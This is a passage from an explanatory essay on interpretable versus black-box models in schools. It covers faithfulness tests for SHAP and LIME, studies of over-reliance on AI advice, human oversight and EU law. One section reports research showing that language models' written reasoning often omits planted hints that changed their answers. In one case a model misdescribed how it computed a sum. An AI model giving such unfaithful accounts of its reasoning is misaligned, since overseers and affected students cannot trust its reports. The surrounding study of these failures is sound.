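The company could truthfully report an improvement from 0.78 to 0.85. But most of that gain comes from the clicks, and the district could get 0.83 with a model its staff can read. The district would have to decide whether the last 0.02 justifies using a black box, and whether collecting the clicks is acceptable at all.

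The district could measure the effect of having more students by repeating the test with records from 2,000 students and then from 20,000. Complex models often gain more from extra records. In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, symbolic regression lost ground to other methods as datasets grew, probably because it favors short formulas, which miss finer patterns. A small district should therefore be wary of results from a vendor that trained and tested its model on a whole state's records.

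Schools would want to know how much video, audio and sensor data add to the records they already have, but studies rarely show this. Fragkiadakis and colleagues found that adding a smartwatch to a camera improved attention estimates only modestly, but they did not test a model based on grades, attendance or clicks. In Glandorf and colleagues' study of lecture videos, a network's representations performed better than readable labels, but the study concerned groups of viewers, not decisions about individual students.

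How researchers divide the data also affects whether a gain in accuracy will last. If clips of Leah appear in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by learning how she in particular looks when bored. Hooshyar and colleagues avoided this by keeping each student's answers in one part of the data. A district that plans to use a system in new schools should also leave whole schools out of training, since cameras, classrooms and ways of recording absences differ between schools.

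### From accuracy to better decisions

The belief that simplicity must cost accuracy has a formal basis. If every simple model also belongs to a larger class of models, the best model in the larger class cannot be worse than the best simple one:

lowest error in the larger class ≤ lowest error among simple models

The inequality is true, but it allows the two errors to be equal. It also compares the best possible model in each class, while a district has only the models it can train on a limited number of noisy records. Of those, the simple one may do better on new students. And the inequality holds only while the inputs and the outcome stay the same. If reading a simple model leads staff to correct the attendance file, a new simple model trained on the corrected file may be more accurate than the old black box.

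There is also no single scale of interpretability on which to plot the trade-off. Bell and colleagues had hoped to give guidelines of the form "an X% increase in explainability results a Y% decrease in accuracy", but gave up because the answer depended on how they measured explainability and accuracy.

Even a real difference in accuracy may have little effect on students. Suppose the district has 500 places for tutoring. A black-box model selects 350 students who would otherwise drop out and 150 who would graduate anyway, while a simple model selects 340 who would otherwise drop out. If tutoring keeps one in ten of these likely dropouts in school, the black box leads to 35 extra graduates and the simple model to 34. Improving the tutoring so that it helped one in eight would raise the simple model's figure to about 42, a much larger gain than the district would get from changing models.

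The same calculation can show that a black box is the better choice. If the action is cheap and almost always works, such as a reminder that prevents a missed enrolment deadline, finding ten more students means helping nearly ten more. A state with 100 times as many students would find 1,000 more. To choose between the models, an institution needs to know which people each one would select and how much the action would help them. An average score on a public benchmark doesn't provide this information.

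## Whether explanations report what the model did

If Leah's district chooses a black box, her parents will learn about her score mainly through an explanation, which could sound sensible and still be wrong. They cannot check it against the network's calculation, because nobody can follow that calculation. Researchers therefore use indirect tests of faithfulness, meaning whether an explanation matches what the model did, and every test they use can pass a wrong explanation or fail a correct one.

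### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers can test an explanation by deleting or changing the inputs it ranks highest and running the model again. If the score barely changes, the explanation probably picked the wrong inputs. But suppose a network gives a score of 0.70 to any student with many absences or many late arrivals, and Leah has both. Replacing her absences with a typical number leaves her score at 0.70, so an explanation that correctly lists absences fails the test. Deletion can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a lesson transcript with its key sentences missing. The score may then change because the transcript no longer makes sense.

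Researchers can also test an explanation by planting a known cause. For example, they might tell an essay-grading model that an earlier teacher gave the essay a C, keep the cases where this lowers the mark, and check whether the explanation mentions it. This test has a clear right answer, but only for the planted cause. To test LIME or SHAP, researchers can apply the method to a model with a short, known formula and compare the explanation with the formula, though a method that works on such a model may still fail on a large network.

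Researchers can also apply several explanation methods to one model and compare the results, but agreement or disagreement alone does not show whether the explanations are accurate. The methods may all mislead in the same way because they share an assumption, or give different but correct results because they measure different things.

Researchers with access to a network's internal numbers can suppress a feature and see whether the output changes as the explanation predicts. If the output doesn't change, the feature may be irrelevant, or another part of the network may be doing the same job. A large intervention can also put the network into a state that no real input would produce.

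Finding an explanation plausible does not test whether it reports what the model did. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) trained a classifier on breast cancer data to 96% accuracy, then trained the same classifier on random labels. The SHAP explanations of the two trained models were hard to tell apart.

### Five explainers on five online courses

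In 2022, Swamy and colleagues compared five explanation methods on neural networks that predicted whether students would pass an online course. The data came from five courses that a Swiss university ran between 2013 and 2015. The researchers first removed students whose grades in the first two weeks made failure almost certain, which left 19,805. Some methods took 30 minutes per student, so they explained predictions for only 100 students in each course, half of whom had passed. The sample included predictions made with high confidence, some of them wrong, and predictions made with low confidence.

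The methods were LIME, two versions of SHAP, DiCE and the contrastive explanation method (CEM), which looks for conditions that must hold for the prediction to stay the same. The researchers converted each explanation into importance scores from 0 to 1 for each measure of behaviour in each week, then compared the scores in three ways.

Spearman's rank correlation compares the order in which two methods rank the inputs:

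ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here n is the number of inputs and d is the difference between an input's two ranks. Identical rankings give ρ = 1. If one method ranks absences, grades and suspensions 1, 2, 3 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, then ρ = 1 − 12/24 = 0.5.

The Jensen–Shannon distance compares the sizes of the scores, treated as shares of a total. If one method divides the importance 90% to 10% between two inputs and another divides it 60% to 40%, both rank the inputs in the same order, but the distance is about 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1. The third technique, principal component analysis, reduces each long list of scores to two numbers, so each combination of method and course can be plotted as a point.

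On that chart, the points clustered by method rather than by course, so an explanation depended more on which method produced it than on the course, its students or the network. The two versions of SHAP nearly matched, DiCE was fairly close to them, and LIME was far from all the other methods. In one course on digital signal processing, the methods' top-five lists contained 13 different measures of behaviour. There would have been five if the methods had fully agreed and 25 if their lists had not overlapped. LIME gave no importance to the early weeks of that course, while CEM picked out behaviour in the first week.

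To find outside evidence of which methods were right, the researchers also trained networks to predict how students would do on one week's assignment, and checked whether the explanations gave weight to the weeks that taught the necessary skills. For week 5, LIME, SHAP and CEM all gave some weight to week 4, which taught prerequisites. For week 9, which built on weeks 5 and 6, LIME did not show the connection, and SHAP and CEM showed it only partly. This is weak evidence, because week 4 is also the week just before week 5, and the networks may not have used the prerequisites at all.

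The study shows that the choice of explanation method can largely determine what a teacher sees. It cannot show which method was faithful, because the researchers did not know what the networks' outputs were actually based on.

### What 26 educators trusted

The same research group then interviewed 26 university educators in science and engineering, five of them as a pilot, for *Trusting the Explainers* (Swamy, Du and colleagues, 2023). The other 21 each considered two related courses. They first chose the behaviours they thought separated passing students from failing ones, then picked the one they trusted most of three unlabelled explanations of a network's predictions. One explanation came from LIME and one from SHAP. The researchers made the third deliberately wrong by switching some signs of success into signs of failure.

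| Course | Chose SHAP | Chose LIME | Chose the wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming, with classroom teaching | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Programming, online only | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Numerical analysis | 6 | 0 | 5 |
| Geometry | 0 | 9 | 2 |

The wrong explanation received 12 of the 42 votes, only slightly fewer than the 14 expected by chance. Only three of the 21 educators picked the same method for both courses. The researchers suggest that people trusted whichever explanation fitted their existing beliefs, but the support for this is weak, because the behaviours educators had chosen beforehand matched their preferred explanation only about 26% of the time.

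Even so, 18 of the 21 came up with at least one idea for improving a course, such as spreading quizzes more evenly. The explanations were therefore useful prompts for discussion, but this is not evidence that they were true. The sample was small, and the researchers recruited largely through their own networks.

These two studies are now mainly of historical interest because they measured agreement and trust but did not directly test whether any explanation was faithful. Swamy's 2025 thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education*, adds interviews with 20 learning scientists about inconsistent explanations and explores a way to train networks so that post-hoc explanations are more stable. Stable explanations can still be unfaithful, since a method that attributed every student's score to absences would be perfectly stable even if the model did not use absences.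 Research from 2026 tests faithfulness more directly and includes explanations produced by language models.

### SHAP and language models on teaching quality

Bueno, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *From Scoring to Explanations*, studied models that score how well teachers give feedback. They used 6,005 transcripts, each covering about 15 minutes of an elementary mathematics lesson and rated by experts on a scale from 1 to 7. They trained eight small language models on the ratings and used SHAP to assign each sentence a share of the score. They also had nine larger language models score the transcripts from written instructions and a few examples, and separately asked each for the ten sentences that mattered most.

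The researchers then deleted the ten top-ranked sentences one at a time and had the same model rescore the transcript after each deletion. For six of the models, they also deleted random sentences of similar length. The table shows the average fall in score per deletion.

| Model | Source of the ranking | Ranked sentences | Random sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT large | SHAP | 0.0329 | 0.0082 |
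| ALBERT base | SHAP | 0.0219 | 0.0075 |
| DeBERTa V3 large | SHAP | 0.0049 | −0.0064 |
| Qwen3 235B | The model's own list | 0.0388 | −0.0036 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | The model's own list | 0.0174 | −0.0076 |
| Mistral Small | The model's own list | 0.0033 | 0.0016 |

Both kinds of explanation did better than random deletion, but the effects were small. Removing all ten sentences lowered BERT large's score by about a third of a point. On average, a SHAP list and a language model's list shared only one or two of their ten sentences (an overlap of 0.085, the number of shared sentences divided by the number of different sentences across both lists). The rank correlation was 0.062, close to no relationship.

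Bueno and colleagues conclude that SHAP is more faithful than the language models' lists. The deletion results within each model only slightly support this. The average fall in score across all the models was 0.018 for SHAP and 0.017 for the lists, and the largest single effect came from a list. The averages can also understate how faithful a good explanation is, because deleting an example of poor feedback should raise the score and offset a fall elsewhere.

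Swapping explanations between models gives the better evidence. Deleting the top SHAP sentence often shifted the larger models' scores immediately, even though the SHAP ranking came from a different model. Deleting the sentences on the larger models' lists had much less effect on the small models.

None of these scores would be much use to a teacher. The best small model was off by 0.96 points on average, the same error as giving every lesson one fixed middle score. The best larger model was off by 1.02. A faithful explanation would identify the sentences that influenced a score, but the score itself would still be nearly uninformative.

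### When the institution chooses the explanation

Low agreement does not by itself show that either kind of explanation is wrong. Defenders of post-hoc methods can reply that the methods answer different questions. Leah's absences, for example, add between 0.15 and 0.30 to her score, depending on the method and which grades it assumes, even though every figure comes from the same network and the same record. Each figure would be misleading only if the district presented it as the answer to a question that its method does not address.

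Bordt and colleagues anticipate this reply and say it is their point, because somebody has to choose the question. When engineers look for faults in their own model, everyone wants the most informative answer. When a bank refuses a loan or a school defends a placement, the institution usually provides the explanation and has an interest in one that is hard to contest. It can choose the method, settings and comparison data without falsifying anything.

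Suppose Leah's district would rather not reopen its attendance records. If it compares her with typical students, SHAP attributes 0.225 of her score to absences and 0.275 to grades. If it compares her with students who have the same number of recorded absences, the baseline rises to 0.35, and SHAP attributes the remaining 0.35 to grades and nothing to absences. Her parents would then receive a correctly calculated explanation that gave them no reason to look for the 12 mistaken absences.

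Counterfactuals leave just as much room for choice. On a public credit dataset with 20 inputs, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. Explanations also depend on the choice of model. On a diabetes dataset, two models made the same prediction in 94% of cases, but their SHAP explanations could differ noticeably even in those cases.

Bordt and colleagues argue that a complicated model generally has no single true reason for an output. An appeal panel would therefore struggle to object if the district chose a convenient explanation, because the panel could not point to the one the district should have given. The researchers advise an examiner who can run the model to ignore the institution's explanations and test the model directly, for example by comparing its outputs for different groups.

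That is good advice for an audit, but it goes too far for an individual appeal. A panel could confirm by running the model once that 12 fewer absences would have put Leah below the cut-off, and a good explanation might prompt it to try. Letting the panel choose the method and the comparison group, or making the district fix both before it scores anyone, would remove much of the district's discretion. Simple models might not fully solve the problem, since a district could also choose among equally accurate ones. Bordt and colleagues expected readable models to be harder to manipulate but knew of no research that had tested this. Their experiments show that institutions could select convenient explanations, but not that any have done so.

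### Reasoning written by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026) argues that institutions should not treat this text as an explanation without further checks. The text counts as faithful only if the answer depends on the steps it describes and it includes every critical cause of the answer. The paper also looks for sound logic, although a faithful account of bad reasoning would include its errors.

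In one example, researchers traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, added 36 and 59. Part of the calculation used memorised patterns, such as adding something near 36 to something near 60. The model got the right sum, but when the researchers asked how it had found the answer, it incorrectly described adding the digits and carrying the one.

Most of the evidence comes from tests with planted hints. Researchers add a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question, keep the cases where the model switches to that answer, and check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. In earlier tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 models whose parameters are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, and training method and model family predicted it better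 than size did. Across all the models, the rate was only 53.9% for hints that appealed to a model's tendency to agree with the user.

These rates are imprecise because they depend on how acknowledgement is judged. Young reports that three ways of judging whether the reasoning had acknowledged a hint gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart on the same 10,276 cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers, so a student who received only the final answer would usually not learn about the hint.

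Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint makes an explanation incomplete, but not necessarily false. They tested three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of the relevant cases. In one further test of those cases, they replaced the reasoning with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In another, they trained the model to forget a single step of the reasoning and checked its answer again. This second test showed that, for one of the models, at least half of the explanations they could evaluate contained a step that affected the answer.

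The models also answered each question many times. When the hint was a professor's opinion, one model had a nearly 90% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 attempts. The other two stayed below 50%, and extra attempts hardly helped with less conspicuous hints. A student normally gets only one explanation, and even the 90% figure is compatible with a low rate for any single explanation. If every attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%.

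The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Suppose the essay-grading model lowers a mark because of the earlier teacher's C but writes only that the argument lacks evidence. That sentence may well have influenced the mark, so it could pass the tests that Zaman and Srivastava prefer, yet it would omit the fact the student most needs in order to appeal. Barez and colleagues accept that written reasoning can be useful for communication and monitoring. But of the 1,000 recent papers they had a language model classify, 21.7% went further and relied on written reasoning as an account of a model's computation or as evidence of safety.

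### Circuit-level accounts

Circuit tracing could in principle check written reasoning against the network's internal steps. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) does this by diagramming the circuits behind selected sentences. It calls the diagrams an approximation of the internal computation because they show the substitute model from *Circuit Tracing*, not the original network, so if a diagram and the written reasoning disagree, either could be wrong.

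Even on short prompts, circuit tracing has captured only a fraction of the computation in a Claude model, and some of the steps it shows may be artifacts of the tracing tools. People have needed a few hours to understand the diagrams for prompts of a few dozen words, and a student's essay is far longer.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, avoid the substitute model by splitting up the network's own parameters. They write each table of parameters W as a sum of simple pieces,

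W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

where each u and v is a list of numbers. For any given input, most of the pieces should be unnecessary. The method therefore removes the apparently unnecessary pieces in many combinations, including ones chosen to do as much damage as possible, and adjusts the pieces until the output stays nearly the same. This deals with a weakness of removing parts one at a time. If two pieces can do the same job, removing either one changes nothing, but removing both reveals that the network needs at least one of them.

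Bushnaq and colleagues then used their account to edit by hand how the model predicts words about emotion, with the effect they expected. Correctly predicting the effect of a change is stronger evidence of understanding than a plausible diagram. But their model has only 67 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Centaur. Their two detailed case studies explain how it chooses between words like "his" and "her" and how it closes brackets, which are much simpler tasks than grading an essay.

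## Whether explanations help people catch a model's errors

Even with a faithful explanation of Leah's score, her counsellor has to decide whether to act on the score. Researchers call it "appropriate reliance" when people follow a model's advice when it is right and override it when it is wrong. In experiments, explanations often make people agree with a model more, including when it is wrong. In several of the exceptions, people could easily check or correct the advice.

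### Why accuracy is not enough

When a model advises someone on a yes-or-no decision, that person's accuracy is

accuracy = a × F + (1 − a) × O

where a is the share of the advice that is right, F is the share of right advice the person follows, and O is the share of wrong advice the person overrides. Suppose a model is right 75% of the time, and a teacher follows 70% of its right advice and overrides 40% of its wrong advice. Her accuracy is 52.5% + 10% = 62.5%. If explanations persuade her to follow 80% of the right advice but override only 30% of the wrong advice, her accuracy rises to 67.5%, even though she now catches fewer errors. She would do better still, at 75%, by agreeing with everything.

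Many early studies reported gains in accuracy that could have come from people following the model more often. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that the models in these studies were more accurate than the people using them. In one study, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% of the time with the model's help, but the model alone was right 87.0% of the time.

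How often people follow a model's advice is also a poor measure of how well they catch its errors. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two-thirds of the advice from a model that is right two-thirds of the time. Their accuracy is 100% if they override only wrong advice, but 33.3% if they override only correct advice.

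Researchers disagree about whether someone who always follows an accurate model is relying on it appropriately. Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, say it is reasonable to defer to a model that should outperform you, even if it turns out to be wrong in a particular case. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls such deference mere compliance. For a single decision-maker, Fok and Weld's standard seems fairer, since nobody can know in advance which advice will turn out wrong. But a district that presents its counsellors as a safeguard claims that they can tell good scores from bad ones, and that claim is false if they can do no better than agree every time.

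### The used-car experiment

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested whether people make better decisions when they can see what a multimodal model concluded from each kind of data. They asked 240 people in Germany and Austria to judge whether the prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Participants saw each car's photographs, technical details and asking price, along with a verdict from OpenAI's GPT-5.1. Three car experts had already determined the correct answers.

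The researchers ran the model three times for each car, once with the photographs, once with the technical details and once with both. Every participant saw the combined verdict, and half also saw the two separate verdicts. Half of each group also saw short written explanations, which made four groups of 60. The researchers registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

| What participants saw | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden | Correct decisions |
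|---|---|---|---|
| Combined verdict only | 68% | 44% | 61.8% |
| Combined and separate verdicts | 72% | 36% | 63.1% |
| Combined verdict, explained | 72% | 40% | 63.9% |
| All verdicts, explained | 77% | 35% | 66.9% |

The group with the most information made the most correct decisions but caught the fewest of the model's errors. No group reached the 75% accuracy it would have had by always agreeing with the model. The experiment had no group without AI advice, so it cannot show how much the advice helped.

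On average across the groups with and without explanations, showing the separate verdicts raised the share of right advice that people followed from 69.8% to 74.7%, but lowered the share of wrong advice they overrode from 41.9% to 35.8%. The resulting gain in correct decisions was not statistically significant. Explanations did produce a significant gain, raising the share of right advice followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. The share of wrong advice overridden fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be chance. Explanations did somewhat better than the separate verdicts, but these results are not evidence that explanations helped people find errors.

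Mishra and colleagues had expected the separate verdicts to be most useful when the photographs and technical details supported different verdicts. They chose the cars so that the combined verdict was right 75% of the time whether or not the separate verdicts agreed. Participants therefore could not use agreement to judge whether the advice was right.

| | Separate verdicts hidden | Separate verdicts shown |
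|---|---|---|
| Verdicts agreed: right advice followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Verdicts agreed: wrong advice overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Verdicts disagreed: right advice followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Verdicts disagreed: wrong advice overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the verdicts agreed, they followed the model more and caught fewer of its mistakes. Seeing a disagreement hardly changed their decisions. They may have treated agreement as a second opinion, although both verdicts came from the same model and could share its mistakes. No one told them what a disagreement meant, and each explanation covered only its own kind of data, so none explained the conflict.

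### How far the result applies to schools

The exact percentages are weak evidence of what teachers would do. The participants were ordinary car buyers who received a fixed payment and never learned whether they had decided correctly, whereas a teacher may know a student well and sometimes finds out later whether a prediction came true. The results for wrong advice also depend on only 16 cars, eight where the verdicts agreed and eight where they disagreed.

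The experiment is more useful as a warning about design. A vendor might display separate engagement estimates from Leah's face, voice and clicks so her teacher can spot a mistake. But if all three are low because Leah is quietly working on paper, their agreement could make the teacher more confident in a wrong result. Disagreement may also be more informative in a real system than in the experiment. For example, Kong and colleagues' sentiment model was wrong more often when text and video pushed its prediction in opposite directions. Mishra and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, showing separate verdicts only when they conflict and telling people what the conflict implies about reliability.

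Extra agreement improved decisions about cars, but it can do more harm in a school. In the district that flagged 2,050 students, only 700 of the flags were right. If explanations led counsellors to accept an extra 10% of the right flags and an extra 10% of the wrong ones, they would act on 70 more right flags and 135 more wrong ones, so most of the additional interventions would be mistaken.

In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants who faced higher stakes tended to defer more to wrong advice, so higher stakes might not make people more careful. People who took longer over a decision rejected more advice, whether it was right or wrong.

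### Earlier experiments

Two older studies shaped this research, though their models are now dated. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most of them with the help of a linear model. In the first two, the model used either two inputs or eight, and people saw either its formula or only its prediction. Every version made the same predictions for typical apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

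People who saw the two-input formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, though Bell and colleagues did not find this advantage for interpretable models in a later study. But people who saw the formula followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-input black box. The earlier study also included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was much too high. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who could not.

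Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers in the formula had distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and the difference between the groups disappeared. In the fourth, a message pointing out the unusual mix of bedrooms and bathrooms largely removed it. A district could copy both ideas cheaply, by asking counsellors for their own view of a student before showing them the score and by flagging unusual records.

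This is evidence that a simple model may not help busy staff notice mistakes. However, the researchers knew from the model's formula that an extra bathroom would distort its prediction. An analyst with time to study a readable model can find weaknesses that a counsellor working through a list of students might miss.

Bansal and colleagues tested post-hoc explanations with 1,626 people, using models about as accurate as the participants. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school entrance test. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the model 84%. People who saw the model's answer and its confidence reached 89%. Those who also saw the words behind the answer highlighted reached 88%, which was not significantly different.

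On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the model's answer made people less accurate when the model was wrong. The researchers then gave people arguments for two possible answers whenever the model's confidence was low. People agreed with the low-confidence answers less often, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

### Results across many experiments

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference, and neither did showing its confidence.

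Whether people or the AI were better at the task mattered much more. The combination beat both by 0.46 when people outperformed the AI, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. One study used the same set-up for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73% of the time. People classified 81% of bird pictures correctly on their own and 90% with the AI's help. When judging whether hotel reviews were fake, they were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better to accept all of its answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

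*AutoAnalysis* (2026), an update by the same researchers, used AI agents to find and analyse studies from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. This time, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. This does not necessarily contradict the earlier result, because people can also improve by agreeing more often with a model that is better than they are. The analysis was also exploratory, and studies with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways.

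Experts make mistakes when they combine AI advice with what they already know. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, while background information about the case did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own information. Leah's counsellor could make a similar mistake by treating her 20 recorded absences and her score of 0.70 as separate reasons for concern, when the score already includes the absences.

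### Experiments with teachers and tutors

The educators in Swamy and colleagues' interviews often preferred a deliberately wrong explanation, but they did not have to decide whether a prediction was correct. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) is a more direct test of whether explanations help people catch a model's errors. In the study, 47 trained tutors and 48 other people judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 gave them advice that was right 80% of the time. Some of the advice came with a written reason, highlighted text or both.

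| Tutors' results | No AI | AI answer only | AI answer and written reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 69.6% | 70.3% | 72.6% |
| Wrong when the AI was wrong | 51.6% | 66.0% | 75.0% |
| Wrong when the AI was right | 25.1% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Seconds per decision | 6.7 | 5.9 | 10.3 |

(In the first column, the second and third rows show how tutors without AI did on the same kinds of cases.) Written reasons made people in both groups more likely to follow the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and did not significantly improve their accuracy. Highlighting had no significant effect on how much they followed the AI. The tutors rejected more wrong advice than the other participants, but they also rejected more correct advice and were less accurate overall. GPT-4 is an old model, and the task was narrow.

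Telling teachers that a mark came from an AI system rather than a colleague can by itself affect how they treat it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. The exercise deserved 8 in one version and 2 in the other, which teachers could work out from a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The researchers randomly attributed the proposed mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

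When the proposed mark was too low, teachers who thought it came from a colleague gave marks about 1.4 points away from the correct one on average. The AI label increased this error by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too high, the label made no significant difference. A student with an unfairly low mark might therefore get less help from a teacher's review if the mark came from software. The experiment did not test explanations, and each teacher marked only one exercise with nothing at stake. Still, even with the list in front of them, many teachers did not fully correct the mark.

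In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), 12 people with teaching experience rated 12 teaching videos, then rated them again after seeing an AI system's scores and reasons. Their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a five-point scale. The researchers had also planted 26 wrong scores. The raters' agreement with each score distinguished the planted errors from the system's correct scores with an AUC of 0.77, so they did not accept every score. But they had been told to check the system's work and had already watched and rated each video themselves, which may have helped them catch errors. The study also had no group that saw scores without reasons, so it cannot show that the reasons helped.

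In a trial with 354 economics students, teaching assistants could keep, edit or discard feedback that an AI tool suggested on essays. Michigan Engineering's *AI helps instructors give better feedback but can't replace them* (2026) reports that students revised their essays better with this feedback than with feedback from people alone. The trial measured the quality of the revisions, not how many of the tool's mistakes the assistants caught.

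*How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* describes a closer test of explanations for school grading, listed in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists register experiments in advance. Teachers in the survey receive no AI grade, an AI grade alone, or the same grade with a short reason and information about the task. Some of the AI grades are deliberately wrong, so the design can distinguish teachers catching errors from teachers agreeing with the AI more often.

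### When explanations helped

Explanations can help when they make an answer easier to check, which Fok and Weld argue is what matters. One result from Bansal and colleagues fits this argument. Explaining the model's answers about book reviews raised people's accuracy by about 5% when the model was wrong. Most people could judge those reviews correctly without help, so a poor explanation may have been easy to recognise.

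An explanation that lists Leah's 20 absences is useful because her counsellor can check the number against a teacher's register in a few minutes. A reason that quotes a sentence from her essay is also easy to check. The comment "the argument lacks evidence" is harder to check because the teacher has to read the whole essay, which is the work the software was supposed to save. There may be no quick way to check an engagement score from an hour of video. The Greek experiment shows that an easy check isn't always enough, since people still have to do it and trust the result over the proposed mark.

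Mishra and colleagues review other studies with positive results. In one, people who were shown which inputs mattered followed more of the right advice and still overrode at least as much of the wrong advice. In another, inconsistencies within an explanation made people rely less on wrong answers specifically. This helped them tell good advice from bad, but it depends on the explanation containing a visible flaw.

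Expertise has mixed effects. People who knew more about cars overrode more of the wrong advice in Mishra and colleagues' experiment, but the trained tutors became less accurate because they rejected correct advice. Mishra and colleagues also cite research on medical images in which more detailed output helped less experienced people most. Expertise seems most useful when it gives someone information the model lacks, such as a teacher's knowledge that Leah was in class on a day she was marked absent.

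People may also do better if they can correct the model's intermediate conclusions, as in Bogani and colleagues' bird study. Mishra and colleagues cite a similar study in which people who saw the model's concepts agreed with it more but were no more accurate. People's agreement matched the model's actual performance only when they could change the concepts.

A warning may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), 93% of people who were warned said they noticed errors, compared with 81.6% of those who weren't. However, these figures are based on what people reported afterwards, and the two groups gave similar estimates of how often the AI was wrong.

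### Human oversight and blame

Many policies allow a public body to use an imperfect algorithm as long as a person oversees it. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that people cannot reliably prevent the harm these algorithms cause. In Green's view, the policies therefore give officials a false sense of security, reduce scrutiny of the algorithm, and let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result".

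Leah's district could, without breaking any rule, buy a poor system, assure the school board that counsellors review every flag, and then blame Leah's counsellor for approving her move. If that counsellor had 200 flags to review, spending five minutes on each would take almost 17 hours. The district would be holding the counsellor responsible for errors they had little time to find and perhaps no way to recognise.

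In the 106 experiments, when people were better than the AI at a task, the two together usually did better than either alone. But a district often buys a system because it expects the system to outperform its staff, and adding a person lowered accuracy when the AI was better at the task.

A stronger reply is that overseers do more than look for errors in a model's output. They may have information the model lacks, like the background information that helped the radiologists, and they can listen to a family and reverse a decision. Leah's counsellor might never have noticed the 12 mistaken absences, but could still correct them once her parents pointed them out. Removing the counsellor because the model is more accurate on average would leave the family with one less person to ask.

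Defenders of oversight can also cite measures that helped in experiments, such as asking people for their own judgement first. Green's objection remains strong against a district that has not checked whether these measures work for its own staff. The district could test this by giving counsellors a practice list that includes known errors and counting how many they catch. If they caught a third, they would probably miss about 900 of the district's 1,350 wrong flags. The district chose the system and set the counsellors' workload, so it should answer for those 900 itself.

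## What the law requires institutions to explain

Leah goes to school in the United States, where no general federal law entitles her to an explanation of her score. In the European Union (EU), she would have that right if software alone had made the decision. A newer EU law, the AI Act, also covers decisions that people make with AI, but most of its duties for schools and vendors do not start until December 2027. None of these laws expressly requires a model that people can understand, though lawyers disagree about how close the EU rules come to requiring one.

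### Automated decisions under EU data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. It allows exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and laws that include safeguards. A state school would probably need a law of this kind. A recital, which guides courts but does not bind them, adds that such decisions should not concern a child. When an organisation makes a solely automated decision covered by Article 22, Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

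Leah's district could argue that a counsellor moved her, so the decision was not solely automated. *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) weakens that argument. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a credit agency's score can itself be the automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A counsellor who approves nearly every flag seems to rely on the system in much the same way. But in that case one company supplied the score to another, and a court might treat a school's own score differently.

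### The Dun & Bradstreet judgment

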